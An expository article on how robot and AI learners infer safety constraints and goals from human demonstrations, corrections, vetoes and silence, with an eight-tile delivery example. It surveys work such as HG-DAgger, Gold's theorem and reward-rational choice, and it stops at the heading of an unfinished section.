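# What an AI learns from human interventions and from human demonstrations

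## Demonstrations, corrections and vetoes: what each one records

A person (the *supervisor*) can teach an AI system (the *learner*) a task by demonstration or by intervention. In a demonstration, the supervisor carries out the whole task, and the learner learns from the recording. In an intervention, the learner does the task while the supervisor watches and interrupts when something goes wrong. A *veto* is an intervention that only stops or blocks an action, as an emergency-stop button does. In a *correction*, the supervisor takes the controls, shows the learner better actions and then hands control back.

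Robot builders now use all of these together. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. Its training began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practised on real robots, while human operators watched some of the runs and took over by remote control when it made mistakes. For each task, the demonstrations, unaided runs and corrections could all go into one dataset. But they are different kinds of evidence, and the differences matter most when the robot has to learn a prohibition, such as not to enter a certain place.

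### The basic terms, from one car

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, taught a real car to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane, one-way road. A *state* is the car's situation at one moment. Their learner received it as seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its orientation, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. An *action* is something the learner can do in a state, here setting a steering angle and a speed. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network. Any such rule counts as a policy, even a bad one (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to end.

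Kelly and colleagues point out that a human driver has many channels of information that the learner lacks. For example, if the driver brakes for a child at the kerb, the log will record the braking but not the reason for it, because none of the seven numbers concerns children. This is true whether the driver was demonstrating or correcting.

A *reward* is a number that scores how good an action or outcome is for the task. The car might earn a point for every metre it covers. In reinforcement learning, the learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over a run, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

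A *safety constraint* is a set of states or actions that the learner must avoid whatever reward they bring. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is still learning to drive. It may perform poorly by driving slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian at any stage of training. The paper defines a catastrophe as anything the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Kelly and colleagues express the same idea as a "permitted set" of states that the supervisor judges to be safe.

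A designer can imitate a constraint with a very large penalty. Saunders and colleagues did this in a comparison on two Atari games, setting the penalty higher than the reward the learner could get in an episode, so that breaking the rule was never worthwhile. But this kind of learner, which has no model of its surroundings to plan with, must do the forbidden thing, or something close to it, before it can learn about the penalty. A self-driving car trained this way might hit a pedestrian before it learned not to.

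When a rule is short enough, the obvious course is to write it down. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classes stated rules and constraints as descriptive feedback, separate from instruction, which includes demonstrations and corrections, and from evaluation, which includes plain verdicts of good or bad. But Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-written checks do not scale to complex settings where accidents take many forms. In those settings the constraint stays unwritten, and the learner has to infer it from what the supervisor does.

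### Demonstrations and the limits of copying

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation. The supervisor drives the machine with a joystick, a keyboard or a second steering wheel, and software stores each state together with the action the supervisor chose in it. The resulting trajectory can be split into separate state-action pairs for training a neural network, with each state as an input and the supervisor's action as the target output.

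*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on a supervisor's recorded demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the network so that its actions are, on average, as close as possible to the supervisor's. For a steering angle, closeness is usually measured by the squared difference between the two angles. For a choice among a few fixed actions, training raises the probability the policy gives to the supervisor's action. Kelly and colleagues first trained their car's policy this way, on 10,000 recorded actions.

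The method assumes that the supervisor's action was right. A less obvious limit is that every state in the data is one the supervisor steered into. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the data come from there. The cloned policy will sometimes be slightly off, and Santana lists some of the reasons: a network too small to reproduce the driver's judgement, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, or a demonstrator who hesitated or overshot a turn. If the car drifts half a metre towards the verge, it enters a state that the demonstrations hardly cover. Its next steering angle is then less reliable, and a poor one takes it further out. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on behaviour cloning for self-driving cars, describes the same process, in which small mistakes carry the vehicle away from the expert's states and its predictions can then worsen rapidly.

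*Distribution shift*, which Santana and many others call covariate shift, is the gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches by its own actions. This gap is why a policy can score very well on recorded demonstrations and still crash. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, since each action affects the states that follow. Work on the DAgger family of algorithms addresses mathematically how quickly these errors can accumulate.

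More demonstrations of the same kind help little, because a good driver will keep producing the same good states. Gao and colleagues report diminishing returns from repeating demonstrations under unchanged conditions, and note that expert demonstrations rarely cover the failures and recoveries a working robot encounters. This is a problem for safety constraints, because a more careful demonstrator leaves fewer recorded states near the thing to be avoided.

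### Corrections

A correction also consists of state-action pairs, but it begins in a state that the learner's own driving produced. In Kelly and colleagues' set-up, the learner drove until the supervisor judged that it had left the permitted set. The supervisor then turned the wheel to take control, steered back to safety, and pressed a button to return control. Only the pairs from the recovery went into the training data, so the data begin in roughly the states that demonstrations don't cover, with the car half a metre from the verge and still drifting. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, says the main advantage of corrections is that they improve coverage of difficult states and reduce the need for full demonstrations.

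This arrangement is *human-gated* because the supervisor decides when control switches, whereas in a *robot-gated* arrangement the learner decides. In ThriftyDAgger, a method in Gao and colleagues' survey, the robot asks for help when a state looks unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task.

A human-gated takeover records both the supervisor's actions and the decision to take over at that moment but not earlier. Behaviour cloning on the recovery pairs uses the actions but discards the timing. It also ignores the reason for the takeover, which can matter a good deal. Gao and colleagues separate protective withdrawals, where the operator pulls the robot out of danger, from demonstrations of how to rescue the task. An operator who grabs the arm because it is about to drop a cup is teaching something different from one who grabs it because it is scrubbing the wrong side.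 Gao and colleagues recommend logging the robot's proposed action, the action that was executed, what triggered the takeover and how the episode ended. Otherwise a run that a human rescued can be mistaken for the robot's own success.

Corrections are not always good data. Amin and colleagues found them useful for fixing large mistakes, but they observe that interrupting a running task is disruptive, that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that takeovers do little to improve subtler things such as overall speed. Their training procedure still marks every corrective action as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their remark about consistency.

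### Vetoes and silence

A veto records much less than a demonstration or a correction. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a learner play Atari games for four and a half hours and block any catastrophic move before it happened. For every state and proposed action, they stored one binary label, blocked or not blocked. Their overseer also sent the game a safe action in place of the blocked one, so the scheme slightly resembles correction. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study a pure veto, an emergency stop that ends the run. The learner can tell from the stop that the behaviour should not continue, but not what to do instead.

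A veto explicitly rejects something the learner did or was about to do, which a bare state-action pair does not. It also takes little effort to give. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, suggest that people find pressing a large red button more natural than supplying actions or scores, and that the signal may be less noisy as a result. However, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that an emergency stop can mean a slow and costly restart, so people tend to avoid it and let the process run. That paper uses "intervention" only for interruptions after which the system can resume at once, whereas robot-learning researchers mostly count emergency stops as well.

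If people are reluctant to press the button, a run without a veto is hard to interpret. A *non-intervention* is a stretch in which the supervisor could have stepped in but did not. It has no label, and researchers differ over what to do with it. Kelly and colleagues leave these stretches out of the training data. Saunders and colleagues store them as "not blocked", which is reasonable when a person has watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Pronovost and colleagues give each step a reward of 0, against −1 for a step that triggers a stop. Amin and colleagues can also keep the learner's unaided stretches, and they use a second network to estimate how much each action helped. The same session of supervised driving could therefore yield four different datasets, depending on how the designer interprets non-interventions. Metz and colleagues note that silence can be read as agreement. They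 add that when feedback is voluntary, the supervisor also chooses which moments receive it, and those moments may not resemble the rest.

### A floor with eight tiles

We can count what each signal conveys in a smaller setting than a road. A delivery robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a desk across a floor with eight marked tiles. Any combination of the tiles may be off limits, and the supervisor knows which ones are but the robot does not. The slow route crosses tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fast route crosses tiles 5 and 6. Tiles 7 and 8 are on neither route, but the robot can reach them if it strays.

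The state is the robot's position and the action is its next move. The robot earns reward for delivering the parcel, and more for delivering it faster. The safety constraint is that it must not enter off-limits tiles, even to save time.

| Signal | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The supervisor drives the robot to the desk over tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4. | Each position on the slow route, paired with the supervisor's next move |
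| Correction | The robot sets out by the fast route and, on tile 5, turns towards tile 6. The supervisor takes over, backs it out to the start of the slow route and lets go. | Positions from tile 5 onwards, paired with the supervisor's moves |
| Veto | The robot is on tile 5 and turns towards tile 6. The supervisor presses stop. | One pair, "on tile 5, move to tile 6", with the label "blocked" |
| Non-intervention | The robot rolls from the storeroom onto tile 5. The supervisor is watching and does nothing. | One pair, "in the storeroom, move to tile 5", with no label |

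The demonstration contains no entry for tiles 5 to 8. The supervisor may have taken the slow route because something on the fast one is off limits, or just out of habit. The veto identifies tile 6 but doesn't show how to get the parcel to the desk, and a robot could avoid further vetoes by never leaving the storeroom. The correction does show a way to continue, but its meaning depends on why the supervisor stepped in. If the robot was heading towards tile 7, the supervisor might have taken over because tile 7 is off limits, or only because it is the wrong way to the desk, and the recorded moves would be the same in both cases.

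We need to find out what each of these signals shows about both what is forbidden and what is wanted.

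## What demonstrations show about what is forbidden

A demonstration of safe behaviour contains *positive examples*, which are states and actions that the supervisor has shown to be permitted, but no *negative examples*, which would be states or actions labelled "off limits". When the supervisor drives the delivery robot down the slow route, the drive shows that tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 are permitted. With eight tiles, there are 2^8, or 256, possible sets of off-limits tiles, and the demonstration rules out every set that includes a tile on the slow route. That leaves 16 sets, one for each combination of tiles 5 to 8.

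Ten more runs down the slow route would leave the same 16. If the robot treats every tile it has not seen as permitted, it may drive over one that is off limits. If it treats them all as off limits, it will be safe but will never find a route the supervisor has not already driven.

### Learning from positive examples alone

The classic result on this problem is in E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), which models a child who hears only grammatical sentences. Gold treats a language as a set of strings. The learner receives the strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all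 the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

The proof uses an adversary who chooses the order of the strings. The adversary repeats a few strings from the infinite language until the learner guesses the finite language containing only those strings, as it must if it can learn every finite language. Then the adversary adds one new string and repeats the larger set until the learner guesses that set, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

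The problem goes away if the learner also gets negative examples, for any class of languages that a program can list and test. The learner works down the list and keeps the first candidate that fits every example so far. Some labelled string eventually rules out each wrong candidate. Positive examples alone never rule out a guess that is too permissive. If the robot wrongly believes that tile 6 is allowed, no safe demonstration can prove it wrong.

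Gold's theorem does not strictly apply to the eight tiles, because there are only 256 candidates and all of them are finite. A robot that assumed every unseen tile was off limits would reach the right answer, provided the supervisor eventually drove over every permitted tile. But a supervisor who is delivering parcels may have no reason to cross tile 7, even if it is permitted. Real demonstrations are worse in this respect than Gold's data, which eventually include everything that is permitted. Real robots also move through continuous space, where there are infinitely many candidate constraints. Gold's proof concerns lists of strings and doesn't cover that case directly, though permissive guesses are just as hard to refute there.

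Gold also suggested that a child might notice that a certain string never occurs where one would expect it, and treat its absence as a negative example. A robot can do something similar if it knows what the supervisor was trying to achieve.

### The better route the supervisor passed up

Suppose the slow route takes 60 seconds and the fast one 50, and the robot knows that the supervisor wants the parcel delivered as quickly as the rules allow. The supervisor would have taken the fast route if it had been allowed, so tile 5, tile 6 or both must be off limits. That leaves three of the four possibilities for that pair, and 12 of the 16 candidate sets. The robot learns nothing about tiles 7 and 8, because a detour over them would have gained the supervisor nothing. It still can't be certain that any particular tile is off limits, whereas a single veto on a move to tile 5 would show that tile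 5 is.

Nearly all work on inferring constraints from demonstrations depends on this forgone-reward argument. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned it into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. The algorithm starts with a safe demonstration, a known cost such as time or path length, and a model of how the robot moves. It then searches randomly for other trajectories that reach the same goal at lower cost. If the demonstration had the lowest cost of any permitted trajectory, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere.

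Next they divide the space into cells and label each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and each more efficient trajectory must contain at least one 1. On our floor, the second rule only requires that tile 5 or tile 6, or both, be 1. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the program sets it to 0 and uses a solver to look for labels for the other cells that meet all the conditions. If there are none, the cell must be unsafe. Tile 5 is not certainly unsafe, because the solver can label tile 6 as 1 instead.

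Knowing that a long trajectory is unsafe somewhere gives little information about where, so Chou and colleagues vary short pieces of a demonstration while holding the rest fixed. If a more efficient version differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe. They tested this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region, which gives about 33.6 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations, used only as positive examples, left 256 of these sets. Adding the more efficient trajectories left 3. No further task could separate those three, because no shorter path ran through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

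They also proved a limit on how deep inside an unsafe region the method can identify states as unsafe. If the robot moves at most a certain distance per time step, demonstrations can only establish that states within that distance of the region's edge are unsafe. Any trajectory that goes deeper has already crossed the edge, and the crossing alone could explain why the supervisor avoided it. For a robot that starts outside the region, the edge matters most, but the method can't detect every edge. When cost is path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the method can infer nothing from it about what lies to either side.

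### Choosing among the constraints that fit

Several constraints often satisfy Chou and colleagues' conditions, with no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. In their model, the supervisor usually takes good routes but sometimes worse ones. A route's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, or zero if the route breaks a constraint.

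Suppose there are only three routes: the fast one, with a reward of 2, the slow one, with a reward of 1, and a rambling one over tiles 7 and 8, with a reward of 0. With nothing off limits, the supervisor takes the fast route 67% of the time, the slow one 24% and the rambling one 9%, so a demonstration of the slow route is mildly surprising. If tile 5 is off limits, the probability of the slow route rises to 73%. It is also 73% if tile 6 is off limits, or if both tiles are, so the ranking leaves these three possibilities tied.

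If tile 7 is off limits as well, the slow route becomes certain. In general, each route that a constraint removes makes the remaining ones more likely, so the best-scoring constraint always forbids everything the supervisor did not demonstrate. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, choosing whichever removes the most probability, and stop when the gain in fit drops below a threshold. At the threshold they used in their experiments, our robot would still forbid tile 7. If the designer had assumed a more careful supervisor by multiplying all the rewards by ten, the robot would not forbid it, because the rambling route would already have a negligible probability. So whether the robot forbids tile 7, which the supervisor has never been near, depends on a modelling choice.

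In Scobee and Sastry's tests on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the method inferred fewer false constraints when given more demonstrations or a stricter threshold. It also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address over-cautious constraints by using demonstrations of more varied tasks. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. On our floor, suppose the supervisor also fetches something from a shelf that can only be reached by crossing tile 5. This shows that tile 5 is allowed, so tile 6 must be the forbidden tile on the fast route. Only 4 of the 256 possible sets of forbidden tiles remain, and they differ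 only in whether they include tiles 7 and 8.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. Then it picks a new constraint that maximises the penalty on the states those policies visit, relative to the states the supervisor visits. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through, but with a penalty. With demonstrations of one task, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and merging them also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the maze.

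Prior knowledge about a constraint can reduce the number of tasks needed to learn it. In simpler tests, where Kim and colleagues specified in advance that the constraint was a straight-line boundary or a speed limit, the algorithm needed demonstrations of only one task.

### Demonstrations as partly labelled data

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *positive-unlabelled learning*. They train a classifier on examples known to be positive and a pool of unlabelled examples that may be positive or negative. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, apply this method to constraints, with the demonstrated states as the positives. To get the unlabelled pool, they train a policy to maximise reward and keep the trajectories that earn at least as much reward as the demonstrations, or more by a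 set margin. Each of these trajectories probably breaks the rule somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless.

A classifier first learns to tell the two groups apart. Its score for a state is the probability that the state came from a demonstration. This is lower than the probability that the state is permitted, because demonstrations cover only part of what is permitted. To correct for this, Peng and Billard divide the score by the *label frequency*, the share of permitted states in the data that are labeled. If that share is 0.4, a state with a score of 0.2 has a 50% chance of being permitted.

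The correction is valid only if every permitted state is equally likely to appear in a demonstration. Tile 7 violates this assumption if it is permitted but useless, because demonstrations will almost never include it. The classifier will then mark it as forbidden whenever the learner's policy reaches it. Peng and Billard also leave the designer to set the label frequency, so the size of the forbidden region depends partly on a guess about how much the supervisor has shown. In two simulated tasks with complicated boundaries, the constraints their method learned matched the true ones better than an earlier method's did. In a third task, with one straight wall, the two methods did about equally well.

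Peng and Billard's learner has to break the rule to find routes with higher reward, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by using the safe demonstrations to train a model that predicts the next state. They randomly change the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and use the model to predict the result. If the altered stretch has a higher reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, they label it a violation and train the constraint on it. They prove that such a stretch must contain a violation if the supervisor's behaviour is the best possible and the model's predictions are exact. Neither condition will hold exactly in practice, so the training treats these labels as approximate.

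Demonstrations can also be evidence of where the boundary lies. At the best permitted trajectory, any small change that raises the reward must break a constraint. So where a small change to the supervisor's path would raise the reward, a boundary is probably nearby.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the unsafe regions the new method learned and the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset scored 0.43, despite having extra data from policies that may have broken the rules. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method cut violations by 35% to 97% compared with that earlier method, though on some tasks the safer policy earned less reward.

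### When more demonstrations do not help

A constraint is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would leave only one candidate. Kim and colleagues give conditions under which demonstrations make a constraint identifiable. Their conditions require demonstrations from as many different supervisor policies as there are pairs of states and actions. Each policy must earn the most reward possible under the constraint, but less than would be possible without it, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. An environment with eight tiles and four moves from each would require 32 such policies.

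Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding. They prove that if the tasks are a random sample, a moderate number of them is enough to learn a constraint that keeps the robot about as safe as the supervisor on new tasks from the same source. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This guarantee is more useful for many robots, but it covers the average task, so an unusual errand over tile 7 could still go wrong.

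*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual way to handle the remaining ambiguity, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. Finding that set exactly is intractable, so programs use greedy methods like Scobee and Sastry's. Preferring small sets also biases the result towards permissiveness. For example, if tiles 5 and 6 are both off limits, the smallest set that explains the demonstrations includes only one of them.

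Even with perfect data, the learner may recover something other than the rule the supervisor had in mind. Suppose the robot is too heavy to stop on tile 5 before rolling onto tile 6. A careful supervisor will avoid both tiles, although tile 5 itself is harmless. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, Kim and colleagues' approach recovers the larger set of all states from which failure is inevitable, which engineers call the *backward reachable tube*. Avoiding the failure states and avoiding the tube lead to the same behaviour, so the learner cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the supervisor intended.

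Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, driving around the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations for each car, the algorithm inferred a larger forbidden area for the sluggish one. This matters when a constraint is transferred to a new machine, because a rule learned from the sluggish car would make the agile car avoid places where it could easily have turned away. For the original machine, an engineer may want the larger area. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to build a control barrier function, a mathematical tool for keeping a system inside a safe set.

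### If the reward is unknown

To use the forgone-reward argument, we need to know what reward the supervisor gave up. If the supervisor prefers the slow route for its view, they gave up nothing by not taking the fast one, and we learn nothing about tiles 5 and 6 from the demonstration. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that researchers usually assume the reward is known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour.

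*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. In one example, a supervisor chooses repeatedly between two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The supervisor prefers the second action and takes it exactly 75% of the time. A stronger preference would produce the same behaviour, because the supervisor is already at the limit. The learner can therefore tell from the demonstrations only that the second action is worth at least about 1.1 more than the first.

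They also show that, for supervisors who vary their actions in the way such models assume, a suitable penalty in the reward can reproduce the effect of a constraint exactly. A robot that watches the supervisor in only one setting therefore cannot tell whether tile 6 is prohibited or merely disliked. The difference affects its behavior when the rewards change, because a robot that has learned a dislike might cross tile 6 for a large enough reward.

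*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, can be combined with constraint inference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that groups demonstrations by what their supervisors seem to care about, then learns separate reward weights for each group and one set of constraints for everybody. If one supervisor cares about speed and another about saving battery, and both avoid a tile that would have saved time and battery, a prohibition becomes a more plausible explanation than personal preference. But a habit that all the supervisors share would still look like a prohibition.

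The argument also assumes that the supervisor comes close to the best permitted result. Chou and colleagues allow for a supervisor who is up to a known percentage worse than the best. If our supervisor is at most 10% slower than the fastest permitted route, a 60-second delivery means the best permitted time is at least 54.5 seconds, so the 50-second route must still include something forbidden. If the supervisor may be 25% slower, the bound drops to 48 seconds, and we can no longer infer that the 50-second route is forbidden.

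Most of the demonstrators in these experiments were algorithms that knew the true constraint and optimised the same reward that the learner was given. The few tests with people had messier results. Scobee and Sastry estimated a reward from walks across an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Their method found the obstacle but missed some of the grid cells it covered and wrongly marked three others as part of it. Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car between obstacles. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its objective value, where lower is better, was less than 90% of the human trajectory's. The recovered constraint had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

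## What a veto tells, and how many are needed

A single veto can settle a question that remains open after any number of safe demonstrations. We can compare the two kinds of evidence by measuring both in bits.

### Measuring a veto in bits

In information theory, the more unlikely an outcome is, the more information it carries. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach p. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and an outcome that was certain carries none.

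*Entropy* is the number of bits we expect from an observation before we know its outcome. We calculate it by multiplying each outcome's bits by its probability and adding the results. The entropy of a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely, and it falls towards zero as one answer becomes nearly certain.

If all 256 sets of off-limits tiles are equally likely, each tile has a 1/2 chance of being off limits. On most floors, fewer tiles are off limits. Suppose each tile is off limits with probability 1/32, independently of the others, and the supervisor vetoes every move onto an off-limits tile and no other move. When the robot tries to enter tile 6, a veto has a 1/32 chance and carries 5 bits, while a permitted crossing has a 31/32 chance and carries 0.046 bits. The entropy of the outcome is 5 × 1/32 plus 0.046 × 31/32, or about 0.20 bits.

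The robot would have to cross about 109 different permitted tiles to learn as much as it does from one veto. But on average only one attempt in 32 ends in a veto, so the typical attempt yields little. A demonstrator who keeps to permitted tiles never provides the 5 bits that a veto does. The drive over tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 provides 0.046 bits per tile, or 0.18 bits in total.

Vetoes carry more information than permitted crossings here only because prohibitions are rare. If each tile had a 1/2 chance of being off limits, a veto and a permitted crossing would each carry 1 bit. If three in four tiles were off limits, a permitted crossing would carry 2 bits and a veto 0.42.

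The forgone-reward argument also narrows the gap between a demonstration and a veto. The chance that at least one of tiles 5 and 6 was off limits was 63 in 1,024, so a slow drive that reveals this gives the robot 4.0 bits, nearly as much as the 5 from a veto. The robot now gives tile 5 a 51% chance of being off limits. Trying to enter it will give about 1 more bit whether or not the supervisor vetoes the attempt, because if the crossing is permitted, tile 6 must be off limits. The robot can get those 4 bits from the drive only if it knows what the supervisor wants, whereas a veto gives it 5 bits without that knowledge.

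Entropy also sets a minimum on the number of attempts. A yes-or-no answer yields at most 1 bit on average, so identifying one of 256 equally likely sets takes at least 8 attempts on average. For the 33.6 million possible sets on Chou and colleagues' 25-cell grid, the minimum is 25. A robot that tests tiles one at a time needs just as many attempts when prohibitions are rare. If each tile has a 1/32 chance of being prohibited, there are only 1.6 bits to learn about the whole floor, but each attempt yields only 0.20 bits, so the robot still needs 8 attempts.

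### Picking an action or ruling one out

The comparison reverses when we measure information about what the robot should do next. Suppose the robot can choose among 32 steering angles, exactly one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be right. A correction that shows the right angle carries 5 bits, while a veto that rules out one wrong angle carries 0.046 bits. These are the same two numbers as before, swapped. With four possible moves, the correction would carry 2 bits and the veto 0.42.

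The gap in information between a correction and a veto widens as the number of possible actions grows. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million combinations. Singling out one combination carries about 23 bits, while ruling one out carries almost nothing. A person with a joystick is not that precise, so a real correction carries less than 23 bits, though still far more than a veto.

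Corrections are much better evidence than vetoes about how to do the task. They can be worse evidence about what is prohibited, because the supervisor may only be fixing a clumsy move. If the supervisor vetoes only prohibited actions, a veto doesn't have this ambiguity.

### When the supervisor is not perfectly reliable

The figure of 5 bits holds only if the supervisor never presses the button by mistake. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a model that allows for mistakes and covers demonstrations, corrections and vetoes. It treats each signal as a choice from a set of options, which the supervisor may never have consciously listed. A *grounding* translates each option into something the robot does. For example, pressing the button has no reward of its own, so the grounding translates it into the robot standing still on tile 5, which does have a reward.

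The probabilities follow Scobee and Sastry's model of routes, except that each reward is first multiplied by a *rationality coefficient*, β, which measures how reliably the supervisor picks the best option. The supervisor chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is very high.

| Signal | The supervisor's options | What each option means for the robot | Probability of the choice |
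|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The robot follows that trajectory | e^(β × reward of the chosen trajectory), divided by the sum of the same term over all trajectories |
| Correction | Every push the supervisor could give the robot | The robot's planned trajectory bends smoothly to pass through the new position | e^(β × reward of the bent trajectory), divided by the sum of the same term over all pushes |
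| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays where it is until time runs out, or it carries out its plan | e^(β × reward of staying put), divided by the sum of the terms for staying put and for carrying on |

If the supervisor is perfectly reliable, a demonstration shows that no other trajectory has a higher reward. Using the off switch shows only that staying put is at least as good as carrying on. A correction shows more than the off switch but less than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. The demonstration showed both that the robot should avoid the rug and that the goal was worth reaching, because some of the alternatives never reached it. The correction showed nothing about the goal, since every trajectory it could have produced still ended there.

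This model infers rewards, so it can represent a prohibition only as a large penalty. It also compares stopping with the whole remaining plan, so if the robot meant to cross tile 6 and then tile 7, the stop does not show which tile was the problem. Saunders and colleagues' labels are more specific because each refers to a single proposed action.

To apply the off-switch formula to our floor, suppose that staying put earns 0, a delivery by the fast route earns 2, and crossing an off-limits tile loses 10. The robot is on tile 5 and about to enter tile 6. With β = 1, the supervisor would press stop 12% of the time even if tile 6 were permitted, and more than 99.9% of the time if it were off limits. A stop therefore raises the probability that tile 6 is off limits from 3% to 21%. With β = 3, the supervisor would stop a permitted move only 0.25% of the time, so a single stop is much stronger evidence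 and raises the probability to 93%.

A robot can also learn from which kind of intervention the supervisor chooses. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading for a goal near some lava, with a supervisor who could either correct it or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the supervisor usually switched the robot off. A robot that considered that the supervisor could have corrected it instead could be surer that lava was bad. In another layout, the supervisor usually corrected the robot, which showed that reaching the goal mattered. Robots that reasoned this way chose better actions in new settings. When the simulated supervisor chose between correction and switching off at random, the same reasoning misled the robots, and Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping it for supervisors who choose badly.

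Researchers often set β to 1, or to some other convenient value, without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when that value is wrong. In their model of an emergency stop, the supervisor sees the robot's whole planned path and picks when to end it, so a ten-step plan offers 11 choices, including stopping the robot before it starts.

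Their simulated supervisors gave feedback on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. One learner assumed β = 1, while another first estimated β from feedback about rewards it already knew. When the supervisors were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed this value did considerably worse than the one that estimated it, whether they learned from demonstrations, emergency stops or comparisons, in which the supervisor picks the better of two trajectories. Assuming too low a β did little harm.

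Our example shows why. If the supervisor hits the button by accident when tile 6 is permitted, a robot that assumes β = 3 becomes 93% sure that the tile is forbidden, while one that assumes β = 1 is only 21% sure and is easily corrected. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake by the supervisor, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The supervisor can also err by failing to press the button, which an overconfident robot will take as permission.

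Estimating β improved learning from emergency stops only slightly when the simulated supervisors cared mainly about immediate rewards, and the difference was not significant. The one test with people had seven participants, who gave demonstrations and comparisons but no stops. No experiment in this work measured how reliably people use a stop button, or whether a single number can describe that reliability.

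Ghosal and colleagues also found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the supervisor was reliable (high β), and less informative when the supervisor was noisy (low β). A noisy demonstrator chooses among all trajectories and often ends up with one that doesn't help the learner infer what the demonstrator wants. With comparisons, the learner can pick two trajectories that are worth comparing. The off switch also offers two options, but one of them is whatever the robot was already doing, so the human's choice may not be very informative.

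### Corrections as cuts

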